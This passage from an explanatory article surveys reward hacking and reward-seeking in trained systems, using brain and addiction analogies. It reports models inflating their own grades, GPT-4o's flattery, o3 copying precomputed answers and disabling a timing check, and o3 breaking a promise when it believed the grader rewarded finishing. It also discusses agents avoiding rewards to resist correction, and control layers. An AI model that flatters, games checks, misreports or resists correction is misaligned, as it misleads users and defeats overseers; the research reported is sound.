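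The researchers then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in a sentence. They compared three ways of setting the reward:

| Version | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

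Each model trained for 500 rounds on 100 examples. When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the model's accuracy was about 0.05. In the control version, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can exploit its reward without abandoning the task.

Comparing the two versions that graded themselves separates the effect of the reward from ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not. Some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because the outside score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words could score low. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, models inflated their grades by about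 0.20 when the grades set the reward and by almost nothing when they did not.

The result is not surprising, since nothing in the self-graded reward depended on the quality of the answer. The researchers also built this weakness into the training, so the models did not have to discover it. But developers increasingly have models grade their own work, and the experiment shows how quickly those grades can become inflated if they serve as the reward. The training method subtracted a running average of recent rewards, so once nearly every grade was close to 1, the prediction error was close to 0 and the models stopped learning, though they continued to give themselves inflated grades.

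### Satisfying a proxy without its purpose

A reward can also fail when nobody interferes with it. Sweetness normally indicates energy in food, but saccharin, which Ahmed's rats chose over cocaine, is sweet and supplies none. An innate reward for sweetness is a proxy, so food manufacturers can satisfy it without providing the nourishment that made it useful.

The best-known experiment on highly processed food suggests that pleasure only partly explains why people overeat it. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, Hall and colleagues (2019) gave 20 adults two weeks of highly processed meals and two weeks of minimally processed ones, and let them eat as much as they liked. The meals offered contained similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fiber. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the processed diet, although they rated the two diets about equally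 pleasant.

Like such food, a flattering answer has the qualities people reward but may not do them any good. The language model corresponds to the manufacturer, and the raters or users whose reactions the answer exploits correspond to the eaters. Training adjusts the model to produce more of whatever they approve of. Food companies have to search for successful recipes themselves, whereas reinforcement learning automates the search.

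In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of over-optimizing a language model against a reward model. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against them. At first, both the smaller model's score and the large model's score rose. With further optimization, the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's began to fall.

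In one method, the language model writes many answers and the reward model picks the best. Gao and colleagues found that the true score then followed

true score = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the true score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, then falls back to 0 at d = 5. Reinforcement learning produced a slightly different curve, also with a peak. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not produce a better true score at a given distance, so in these experiments it mainly had the effect of stopping early.

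The "true" score was the output of a reward model, so the exact curves may not apply to human judgments. Later researchers looked for ways to delay the decline. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined the scores of several reward models, so that an answer had to exploit all of them at once. This helped but did not solve the problem, because the models often made the same mistakes.

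### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

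The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 on the main reward and 8 on user approval.

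| Weight on main reward | Weight on user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Neither reward has changed, but the flattering answer now wins. Users' approval had some value as a measure, and the model did not have to tamper with it.

OpenAI's pre-release checks relied partly on similar evidence. Its standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. This account comes from OpenAI, which did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up reward.

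### Cheating on tasks that a program checks

Replacing human approval with an automatic check removes the reward for flattery, but a model may still pass the check by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of attempts at one large set of software tasks and in 30.4% of attempts at a set of AI research tasks. On the research tasks, the model could see the code that calculated its score, which may explain much of the difference. The figures are for a model from early 2025 and are weak evidence of how often newer models cheat.

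In one case, o3 had to make a program run faster. It wrote code that found the correct answer already calculated by the scoring program, returned that answer, and disabled a step needed to time the program accurately. Copying the answer let o3 pass the check without doing the work, and interfering with the timing was a form of wireheading, so a single solution can combine the two. This does not prove that the model wants a high score, because training can also reinforce a trick that the model first found by chance.

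## Whether trained agents come to want their reward

If a trick that earned reward stopped working, an AI system that wanted reward would look for another way to score well, while one that had only formed a habit would keep using the trick for a time. People use the brain as evidence both for and against the idea that training makes systems want reward. Humans learn from reward but mostly seem to want other things, such as friends or their children's success, which is used as evidence against the idea. The evidence for it is that some people become addicted to drugs.

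### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce systems that seek reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both, so an agent can earn a lot of reward without being a reward optimizer.

His argument starts from the update formula, in which reward only makes some actions more likely in some situations. The formula does not require the agent to have a concept of reward.

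What an update strengthens also depends on what the agent was already computing. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing information about trash and cans when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its routines for finding and picking up trash. Later the robot learns what the button does. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and so put away less trash. Because it has learned to care about trash, it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for the same reason.

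Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue reproductive success as such. Selection also favors whatever goes along with reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object in its world, training equally favors seeking reward, the goal and red things. Some learning methods provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner considers the proofs irrelevant to real agents, which never try most of the actions open to them.

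Turner expected capable agents to care about reward a little. He thought most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward, they would be choosing as a reward optimizer would. But Turner doubted that pleasure and reward are the same, and the evidence that wanting and liking are separate supports him.

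Turner has since narrowed the argument. In November 2022 he withdrew the claim that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it. In September 2023 he limited the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods such as PPO that do not plan with a model of the world. He also dropped the assumption that an agent will form other goals before it has any concept of reward. A language model's pretraining text already describes rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning could strengthen computations about them from the start. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously.

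### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, replied in a comment on the essay that an agent that understands the world well will usually get more reward by doing whatever it expects will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Suppose a grader judges 95 of 100 tasks correctly and rewards only a bad answer on the other 5. An agent that always does the task properly is rewarded 95 times, while one that predicts what the grader will reward can be rewarded all 100 times, so training favors the second agent.

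Steven Byrnes answered that an agent may never try the actions that would reveal the difference. Christiano thought this would protect the original goal only if the reward matched the task almost perfectly. The flawed reward functions and reward models in earlier sections suggest that it rarely does. But an agent could earn all 100 by learning five separate tricks, without any general interest in the grader. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest when the grader's mistakes are too many and too varied to learn one at a time.

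Christiano also questioned the use of humans as evidence. He thought the brain does much more than search for behavior that earns reward, and doubted that rewards explain people's fear of death or their hopes for their children. If he is right, the fact that people care about things other than reward is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning alone would produce.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that a training method that does no planning can still produce a system that pursues reward. For example, a network might repeatedly choose between two levers, of which only the left gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left, and if the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps choosing left until someone retrains it. A network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, like Wang and colleagues' artificial network, can learn to switch after a few failures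 without retraining.

The example shows that ordinary training can produce a system that tracks reward and acts to get more of it. But this network received its rewards as input, whereas a language model normally does not see its score while it writes. The levers also have no purpose apart from delivering reward, so Turner's test, in which an agent must choose between the task and the reward, does not apply.

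Other systems pursue reward because their designers built them to. The Go program AlphaGo searches for moves with the highest estimated chance of winning, and winning is its reward. Using a reward model to pick the best of many answers also maximizes the score, regardless of what the language model has learned to do. The limit Turner set in 2023 excludes systems that plan like AlphaGo.

Seth Herd goes further, arguing that any learner that generalizes well enough will come to aim at reward, and that people already do, though badly. Many people say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a life of perfect pleasure, and Herd suggests this is because the thought of abandoning their families is vivid enough to outweigh all the pleasure they predict. This is possible, but it is hard to think of a choice that could not be explained the same way.

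### The heroin example

The objection to Herd's proposal is that people can avoid heroin however rewarding it would be. This also fits Turner's argument, because a reward that a person has never received cannot have strengthened anything in them. But some people who try heroin come to value it above almost everything else, so experiencing a reward can also make a person want it.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes an agent that plans ahead and compares plans by how desirable it currently finds them. It cannot use its reward system to find out how good something untried would be. When a reward arrives, a separate and much simpler process compares it with what the agent expected and adjusts the agent's desires. The agent as a whole therefore learns from reward, but the part that plans pursues its current desires.

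Suppose someone gives an evening with friends a value of 2 and heroin a value of −1, because heroin makes them think of addiction. A first dose would bring a reward of 10. The planner chooses the friends, even if the person has read exactly how heroin affects the brain. If they take heroin anyway, and the learning rate is 0.5, its value rises to −1 + 0.5 × (10 + 1) = 4.5, so the planner chooses heroin the next time.

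This separates knowing that something is rewarding from desiring it. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, says he is sure it would cause intense feelings, but imagining it leaves him mostly unmoved. The separation is not complete, because bodily needs can change desires immediately, as they did in the rats that suddenly craved salt. Byrnes's explanation is that the brain learns to predict the taste, while innate circuits set how desirable it is at the moment.

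Herd's point about withdrawal weakens the heroin example as evidence against reward-seeking. If a dose brings a reward of 10 and then thirty days of withdrawal at −1 each, the total is −20, so a planner that cared only about reward would also refuse it. A drug with no lasting harm would be a better test. The imaginary pleasure machine comes close, but the only evidence from it is what people say they would do.

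An agent may also avoid a reward to protect its present desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), which concerns possible future AI with human-like general intelligence (AGI), Byrnes writes that he has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted, and he calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. An AI system that understood its own training might similarly avoid rewards that would change its desires. Its developers would welcome this if they liked those desires, but not if they were trying to correct them.

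A language model in training has less control over its experience than a person who avoids cigarettes. Developers choose the tasks and sample many answers to each one. If a model cheats in 1 answer out of 1,000, 1,000 groups of 8 answers will contain about 8 cheating answers. When a cheating answer is the only one in its group to pass, GRPO strengthens it considerably. To avoid this, the model would have to keep its rate of cheating close to zero.

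Byrnes therefore does not expect an agent's desires to stay far from the reward for long, because each update brings them closer to what the reward function rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. He thinks this tends to produce agents that exploit their rewards, and that an agent might eventually try to control the people who supply its feedback. His conclusion is less reassuring than Turner's, although both reject the idea that an agent automatically plans to maximize reward.

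### When reward itself could become a goal

Byrnes distinguishes between wanting more reward, other things being equal, and wanting only reward. He thinks nearly all people have the weaker desire, if wanting to feel good counts, and hardly anyone has the stronger one. His account suggests that the desire usually stays weak because learning may mostly credit whatever came just before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal itself comes slightly too late to be credited.

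Another reason is a form of Kamin's blocking. A child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later they learn that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward. But candy already predicts it fully, so no prediction error is left, and the idea of those signals gains no value of its own.

A language model may learn in a different order. It learns about graders from text before it receives any reward, so the idea of a grader need not have been blocked. Many training tasks also have the grader in common. Turner's essay acknowledges that varied training might strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, but strengthen the routines specific to each task only some of the time.

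The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, each with its own cue, and all ten share another cue, the presence of a grader. All cues start with a value of zero and have the same learning rate, and every task ends in a reward of 1. Each error changes the grader cue and one task cue by the same amount, so the grader cue always equals the sum of the ten task cues. Learning stops when the grader cue and each task cue add up to 1. The grader cue is then 10/11, or about 0.91, and each task cue is about 0.09. Byrnes uses blocking to explain why people rarely live for reward. Language models do not learn by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but the example shows how blocking could have the opposite result in a system trained on many graded tasks.

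### Cheating as evidence of motive

Turner has argued that reward hacking by language models does not refute his essay, because the term covers two kinds of behavior. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests. A reward optimizer would care about the score itself, and might change the program that calculates it. Turner thinks nearly all the known cases are the first kind. The o3 model's interference with the timing of its own program is harder to classify.

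Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar distinction. It counts a model that tries to maximize its reward on the current task as a reward-seeker, but not one that only wants to hard-code the answers to faulty tests. It also describes a model that wants developers to choose it for deployment and would give up reward to achieve this.

A model's stated reasons are not enough to show whether it wants reward. Turner points out that when a model writes that a certain step will earn more reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying how AI systems talk in the text it was trained on. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

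He finds some support in an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a Claude model, step by step, toward changing its own reward function. The model changed it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong urge to tamper, but a model could choose every action for the reward it expects without changing the program that calculates that reward.

Anthropic nevertheless found in late 2025 that models trained to reward hack also misbehaved more on prompts unlike those in their training (cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that such cheating is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, although the model may still generalize in undesirable ways.

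The shortcut earns the same reward whether or not the instructions allow it, so reward alone cannot explain why the results differ. What the model learns also depends on whether it was disobeying instructions, which fits Turner's claim that reward does not determine an agent's goals by itself. But the wider misbehavior does not reveal what the model wants, since it might have started to pursue reward or simply have learned that instructions do not matter.

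### Models that can see their payoff

A more direct test is to make the task and the payoff conflict. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, used reinforcement learning to train language models in an artificial world where a display, such as an account balance, showed what the model stood to gain. The models learned to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in new kinds of task. When the researchers changed which actions raised the displayed payoff, the models switched to those actions. Models that had never been shown a display stayed honest.

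The training contained only harmless tasks about money. Yet a model that otherwise always chose the safe action chose an unsafe one when a display showed a payoff for it. It returned to the safe action when the researchers hid the display. The result held for models of several sizes and families.

These models gave up the task for a payoff, which is the kind of choice Turner's definition describes. But the number on the display was a signal that had accompanied reward in training, not the reward itself. Che and Wu call the behavior an addiction, although it is closer to that of an animal that has learned to follow a cue for food. The experiment shows that a model can learn to pursue a visible payoff if doing so is rewarded, and that this can override its safety training. Training usually has no such display, so the result is weaker evidence about whether models come to seek rewards they cannot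 see.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested models that could not see their reward. As long as the grader rewards helpful behavior, a model that wants to please the grader behaves just like one that wants to help its users. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader, and they call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior changes in response.

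Telling a model what the grader prefers would not work well, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. The researchers instead trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and other parties preferred. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the models had no examples of this behavior to copy.

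Early attempts, which used documents about only one party, failed. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style might assume that users liked it too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences on harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and trained a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. If the model used single quotes 80% of the time when the grader wanted them and 30% of the time when the other party did, the gap in the grader's favor would be 50 percentage points.

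To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. This may be because the original model already favored the grader. Changes in the gap are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute size.

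The researchers then tested four versions of o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew as training went on, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later models had not just become more obedient to anyone the documents described.

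A further experiment concerned honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
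|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is weaker evidence than the 9%, because the late model broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. When it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Reading so much about honesty may have made both versions more honest, but this cannot easily explain why the two sets of documents affected the late model so differently. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

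Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favor on one matter of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that trick. Training that produces reward hacking can apparently also increase reward-seeking, though Turner is right that the two are different.

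The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The results would not meet Turner's standard for changing his mind, which requires a model to choose reward over the task in varied settings and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

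Signals inside newer models suggest that the models can think about graders without writing about them, and that these thoughts affect behavior. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward. Most of the changes Anthropic saw were superficial, such as stylistic habits that graders favor.

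None of these tests can distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained, because both would do what they expected the grader to reward. They might behave differently if they learned that the grader no longer influenced them, since a model that had sought approval only to avoid retraining would have no reason to continue.

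## Whether the brain supports adding control layers to AI

A control layer is a mechanism beside the main reward that limits what a system learns or does. Several writers on AI safety see the brain as a reason to build such layers. Their arguments differ in detail, but the general case has four steps:

1. Systems that learn from reward tend to pursue proxies at the expense of what their designers wanted.
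2. Brains learn from reward.
3. Brains mostly stay within bounds because other systems in the brain restrain the pursuit of reward.
4. AI systems that learn from reward therefore need similar restraints.

There is good evidence that reward learners exploit proxies and that brains learn from reward. It is much less certain that internal restraints keep the brain's reward-seeking moderate. Someone who never becomes addicted to heroin may have strong self-control, or may never have tried it. The rats in Olds and Milner's experiment kept pressing the lever for brain stimulation, so animals may usually seem moderate partly because they cannot stimulate their own reward systems directly. Even if restraints explain the moderation, the case for adding control layers to AI needs further evidence that similar restraints would work in a very different kind of system, and that no alternative would.

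### Proponents of learning from the brain

Mineault and colleagues write that "evolution has shaped the brain to impose strong constraints on human behavior," and they think these constraints let people learn from society and take part in it. They suggest that researchers who understood the constraints might be able to transfer them to AI. But they do not consider humans reliably safe, citing warfare, systematic biases and favoritism toward family and political allies. They therefore propose copying selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, which is more modest than concluding that AI needs what the brain has. They would check each choice against safety goals and evidence.

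*Alignment as Neural Integration*, an essay on an online forum, proposes treating AI as a new cognitive layer subordinate to the limbic system, a traditional name for brain regions involved in emotion and motivation. The essay relies on studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which combines emotional signals with reasoning. These patients can still analyze their options logically but make disastrous decisions in everyday life. The neurologist Antonio Damasio attributed this to the loss of somatic markers, feelings that indicate how much an outcome matters. The essay concludes that emotion keeps human reasoning focused on what matters, and that human emotion should do the same for AI.

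The essay models this connection on the anterior cingulate cortex, which it describes as detecting conflicts between a person's plans and motives. A chat window only passes text back and forth. The author instead wants an interface that keeps a lasting record of a person's values and compares the AI system's output with it.

This is nearly the reverse of the usual argument, in which reasoning restrains desire. If Damasio is right, the systems that make people want things also help keep them sensible, so the brain does not divide neatly into a part that seeks reward and another that restrains that part. The author admits that the division between cortex and limbic system is a simplification.

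The essay also argues against simply adding a check at the end. Feelings influence which options a person considers, so human values should shape an AI system's processing "at every level". The author sees present training methods as added on afterward by comparison. The essay therefore supports building values into AI more than adding control layers.

A commenter doubted that the brain's arrangement would carry over to AI, because emotion and reasoning share a body and neither can survive without the other, whereas a superintelligent AI might be able to run a civilization without people. The commenter also thought that a related proposal, in which a desire system steers the rest of the AI, would only shift the problem to getting the desires right.

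In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) also starts from natural intelligence but is skeptical of many control layers. He argues that advanced AI should have innate features that "limit or expose misalignment before it becomes dangerous", and should learn ethical principles from the start of training. He compares the current practice of training a model first and correcting it later to civilizing an adult raised by wolves. He expects continuous monitoring to fail with systems that can out-think people, and he calls kill switches counterproductive and futile. He thinks advanced AI will, at best, behave as well as well-behaved people and trained animals.

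### Prefrontal control

The prefrontal cortex is the most obvious candidate for a system that restrains reward-seeking. Damasio's patients show that damage to one part of it can lead to very poor choices, though poor judgment is not quite the same as failing to resist impulses. *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* (Koechlin, 2014) cites more specific evidence that regions near the anterior cingulate cortex help suppress established responses.

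Koechlin also proposes a theory of what prefrontal control does. The striatum runs the animal's current strategy, which reward prediction errors gradually adjust. The prefrontal cortex tracks the strategy's reliability, meaning the probability that it still suits the situation, and triggers a change when this falls below 0.5. In simplified form, each outcome updates reliability, ρ, like this:

ρ ← ρP / (ρP + (1 − ρ)Q)

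P is the probability of the outcome under the strategy, and Q is its probability if the strategy no longer applied. The brain cannot know Q, so the theory treats every outcome as equally likely. With two outcomes, Q is 0.5.

Suppose an animal's strategy predicts a reward with 90% probability, and its reliability is 0.9. If the reward fails to arrive, P is 0.1 and reliability falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.05) = 0.64. After a second failure it falls to 0.26, so the animal drops the strategy and builds a new one from others in its memory. In primates, according to the theory, outside cues can also lower reliability, so an animal can change its strategy before a prediction fails.

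This restrains outdated behavior, but not reward-seeking in general. The brain has no reason to drop the strategy of taking a drug that reliably has its expected effect. In the example, one more expected reward would raise reliability from 0.9 to 0.94. An AI with this kind of control would likewise have no reason to drop a trick that reliably gets bad code past a faulty test. Something else would have to detect that the reward was the wrong one to pursue.

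Prefrontal control also depends on reward learning. In Koechlin's theory, it chooses among strategies that were learned from reward, and in the theory of meta-reinforcement learning, dopamine trains the prefrontal network. The control can still be useful, because a person can learn from experience that giving in to an impulse has bad results. But the same abilities can also help someone plan how to get a drug.

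Addiction is an important test because it is where people most need restraint. Brain scans of people with addictions often show reduced prefrontal activity during tasks that require self-control. However, comparing people who are already addicted with people who are not cannot show whether drug use weakened self-control or weak self-control made drug use more likely. Control might also fail without weakening if habits bypass it, as they do in Keramati and Gutkin's 2013 model of addiction.

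Most people who try drugs do not become addicted, so something usually limits their use, and prefrontal control may well be part of it. But prefrontal control has two properties an engineer would not want in a safeguard: it shares its training signal with the behavior it is supposed to limit, and it seems least dependable when the reward is strongest.

### Drive-reduction reward

Satiation is a different kind of restraint, because it changes the reward itself. In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin defined reward as the reduction of a drive, which measures how far the body's needs are from being satisfied. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, describes their theory and uses this version of it:

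D = h₁² + h₂² + …

r = D(before) − D(after)

Each h is the level of one need, with 0 meaning satisfied, and D is the total drive. If a snack lowers an animal's hunger level from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward is 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39. The same snack gives a reward of only 0.09 at a hunger level of 0.3, and no reward at 0.

The total reward also has a limit. Suppose hunger falls from 0.8 to 0.5, rises to 0.6 as time passes, then falls to 0.2.

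| Change in hunger | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

Each value of the drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The drive cannot fall below zero, so the animal can never collect more than 0.64, however often it eats. Metoyer proves that the same cap applies when later rewards count for less.

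The cap holds only if growing hunger counts as a loss. Without the −0.11, the total here would be 0.71, and the animal could earn unlimited reward by repeatedly getting hungry and eating.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximizing this kind of reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. Other researchers have suggested that such bounded rewards would be safer for AI, because extreme behavior would earn nothing extra. A system seems to have little reason to exploit its reward if it can gain only a fixed amount that way.

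### An agent that could reset its needs

Metoyer tested this reasoning in a simple simulated world. An agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned a reward of up to 1 for doing so, with more for finishing sooner. It also had three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need began at 0.5, so the starting drive was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The needs grew a little with every step, and the agent earned drive-reduction reward for reducing them.

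In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent a button that set all three needs to zero. Agents trained with the button learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, agents learned the task in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

The agents would have earned more by doing the task. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, but one that pressed the button at the start and then went to the goal could add nearly 1 to that. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first task and found that the best solution that used the button was always worth at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

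The paper calls this wireheading, but the agents did not press the button constantly, and their behavior stayed close to random. Depending on the settings, they typically pressed it on 6 to 27% of steps, while an agent choosing at random would press it on 14%. They usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the agents could keep their needs low and get most of the available relief by acting almost randomly. The frequent small rewards may then have outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal. Almost every agent reached the goal by chance early in training, but very few learned to reach it again.

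Charging the agent for each press solved the problem, if the price was high enough.

| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On a smaller grid, Metoyer calculated that the best policy would stop using the button at a penalty of about 0.011. Yet Metoyer had predicted that, even at a penalty of 0.1, agents would keep pressing it and only 3 of 20 would learn the task.

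The drive-reduction reward helped when agents had no button to reset their needs. In one comparison, 20 of 20 agents learned the task with this reward, and 11 of 20 learned from the task reward alone. With both the drive-reduction reward and the button, only 1 of 20 learned. The benefit probably came from the one-time rewards for picking up the key and opening the door rather than from satiation, because agents whose needs never grew back learned just as fast.

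Some agents also got stuck without a button. When their needs grew quickly, they repeatedly picked up and dropped the same key because each pick-up relieved a need. This happened in 18 of 20 runs at one growth rate, even though it left the other two needs unmet and earned the agents much less than doing the task. The behavior did not last in the second task.

Metoyer used one learning method with nearly the same settings throughout, and real systems may not have a free button that is always available. Metoyer also explicitly makes no claim about evolved rewards, so the paper does not show that satiation fails in animals. A hungry animal normally has to eat to stop being hungry, so its relief depends on getting the food it needs. When researchers have let animals bypass this kind of requirement, satiation has not restrained them either. The mice described earlier, for example, never tired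 of stimulating their dopamine neurons.

The experiment shows that limiting reward is not enough to make a learner safe. The penalty worked better partly because the agent could not reset it. But Metoyer knew which action to penalize, and developers of a language model often will not know in advance which action is equivalent to pressing the button.

### Penalties and limits

Control layers for language models raise the same issues as Metoyer's button. A layer is more useful if its signal does not depend on the reward it is meant to restrain and the system cannot manipulate that signal. Tests must still show that the layer works.

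The penalty for drifting from the starting model is calculated independently of the reward model's score, so a flaw in the reward model cannot corrupt it. A model can reduce the penalty only by staying closer to its starting point.

However, the penalty measures how much a model changes, whether or not the change is harmful. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its answers, and cheating scores 1 while everything else scores 0. If training makes it cheat every time, its average score rises by 0.9. The probability of cheating has grown tenfold, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. Raising β to 1 makes the penalty 2.3, which outweighs the gain and is enough to prevent this. But a model that went from solving 10% of problems honestly to solving all of them would incur the same penalty. Gao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since the penalty mainly had the effect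 of stopping training early.

A constraint instead limits a separate measure of harm. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, a method that applies a constraint while a language model is writing, without changing the model's parameters. A cost model scores the harmfulness of the text so far, and each answer has a budget of 10. InferenceGuard repeatedly generates several continuations and keeps the most promising ones. A continuation that uses up the budget gets a penalty too large for any amount of helpfulness to offset.

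This can give different results from subtracting harm from helpfulness, as in these invented figures:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Helpfulness − 0.5 × harm | Helpfulness − 1 × harm | Within the limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 4 | −2 | No |
| B | 6 | 8 | 2 | −2 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

With a weight of 0.5 on harm, A wins but breaks the limit. With a weight of 1, C wins, which is safe but less helpful than it needs to be. No weight makes B win, although B is the most helpful answer within the limit. Ji and colleagues saw both problems in their tests, where every method that subtracted a weighted penalty failed to keep within the limit and was too cautious about answers that were already safe.

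InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the limit for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had been trained for safety. The "almost surely" in the paper's title refers to a mathematical guarantee for an ideal policy. The practical method can fall short of that guarantee, as it did with Alpaca.

The guarantee also applies only to the cost model's score, which, like the separate reward model's score, is a proxy. The language model's parameters stay fixed, so it is not trained to exploit the cost model's errors, but choosing among many continuations can still favor text whose harm the cost model underestimates. Ji and colleagues also measured safety with the cost model's scores, so their main results could not reveal such mistakes. They left jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, for later work.

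### Filters on outputs

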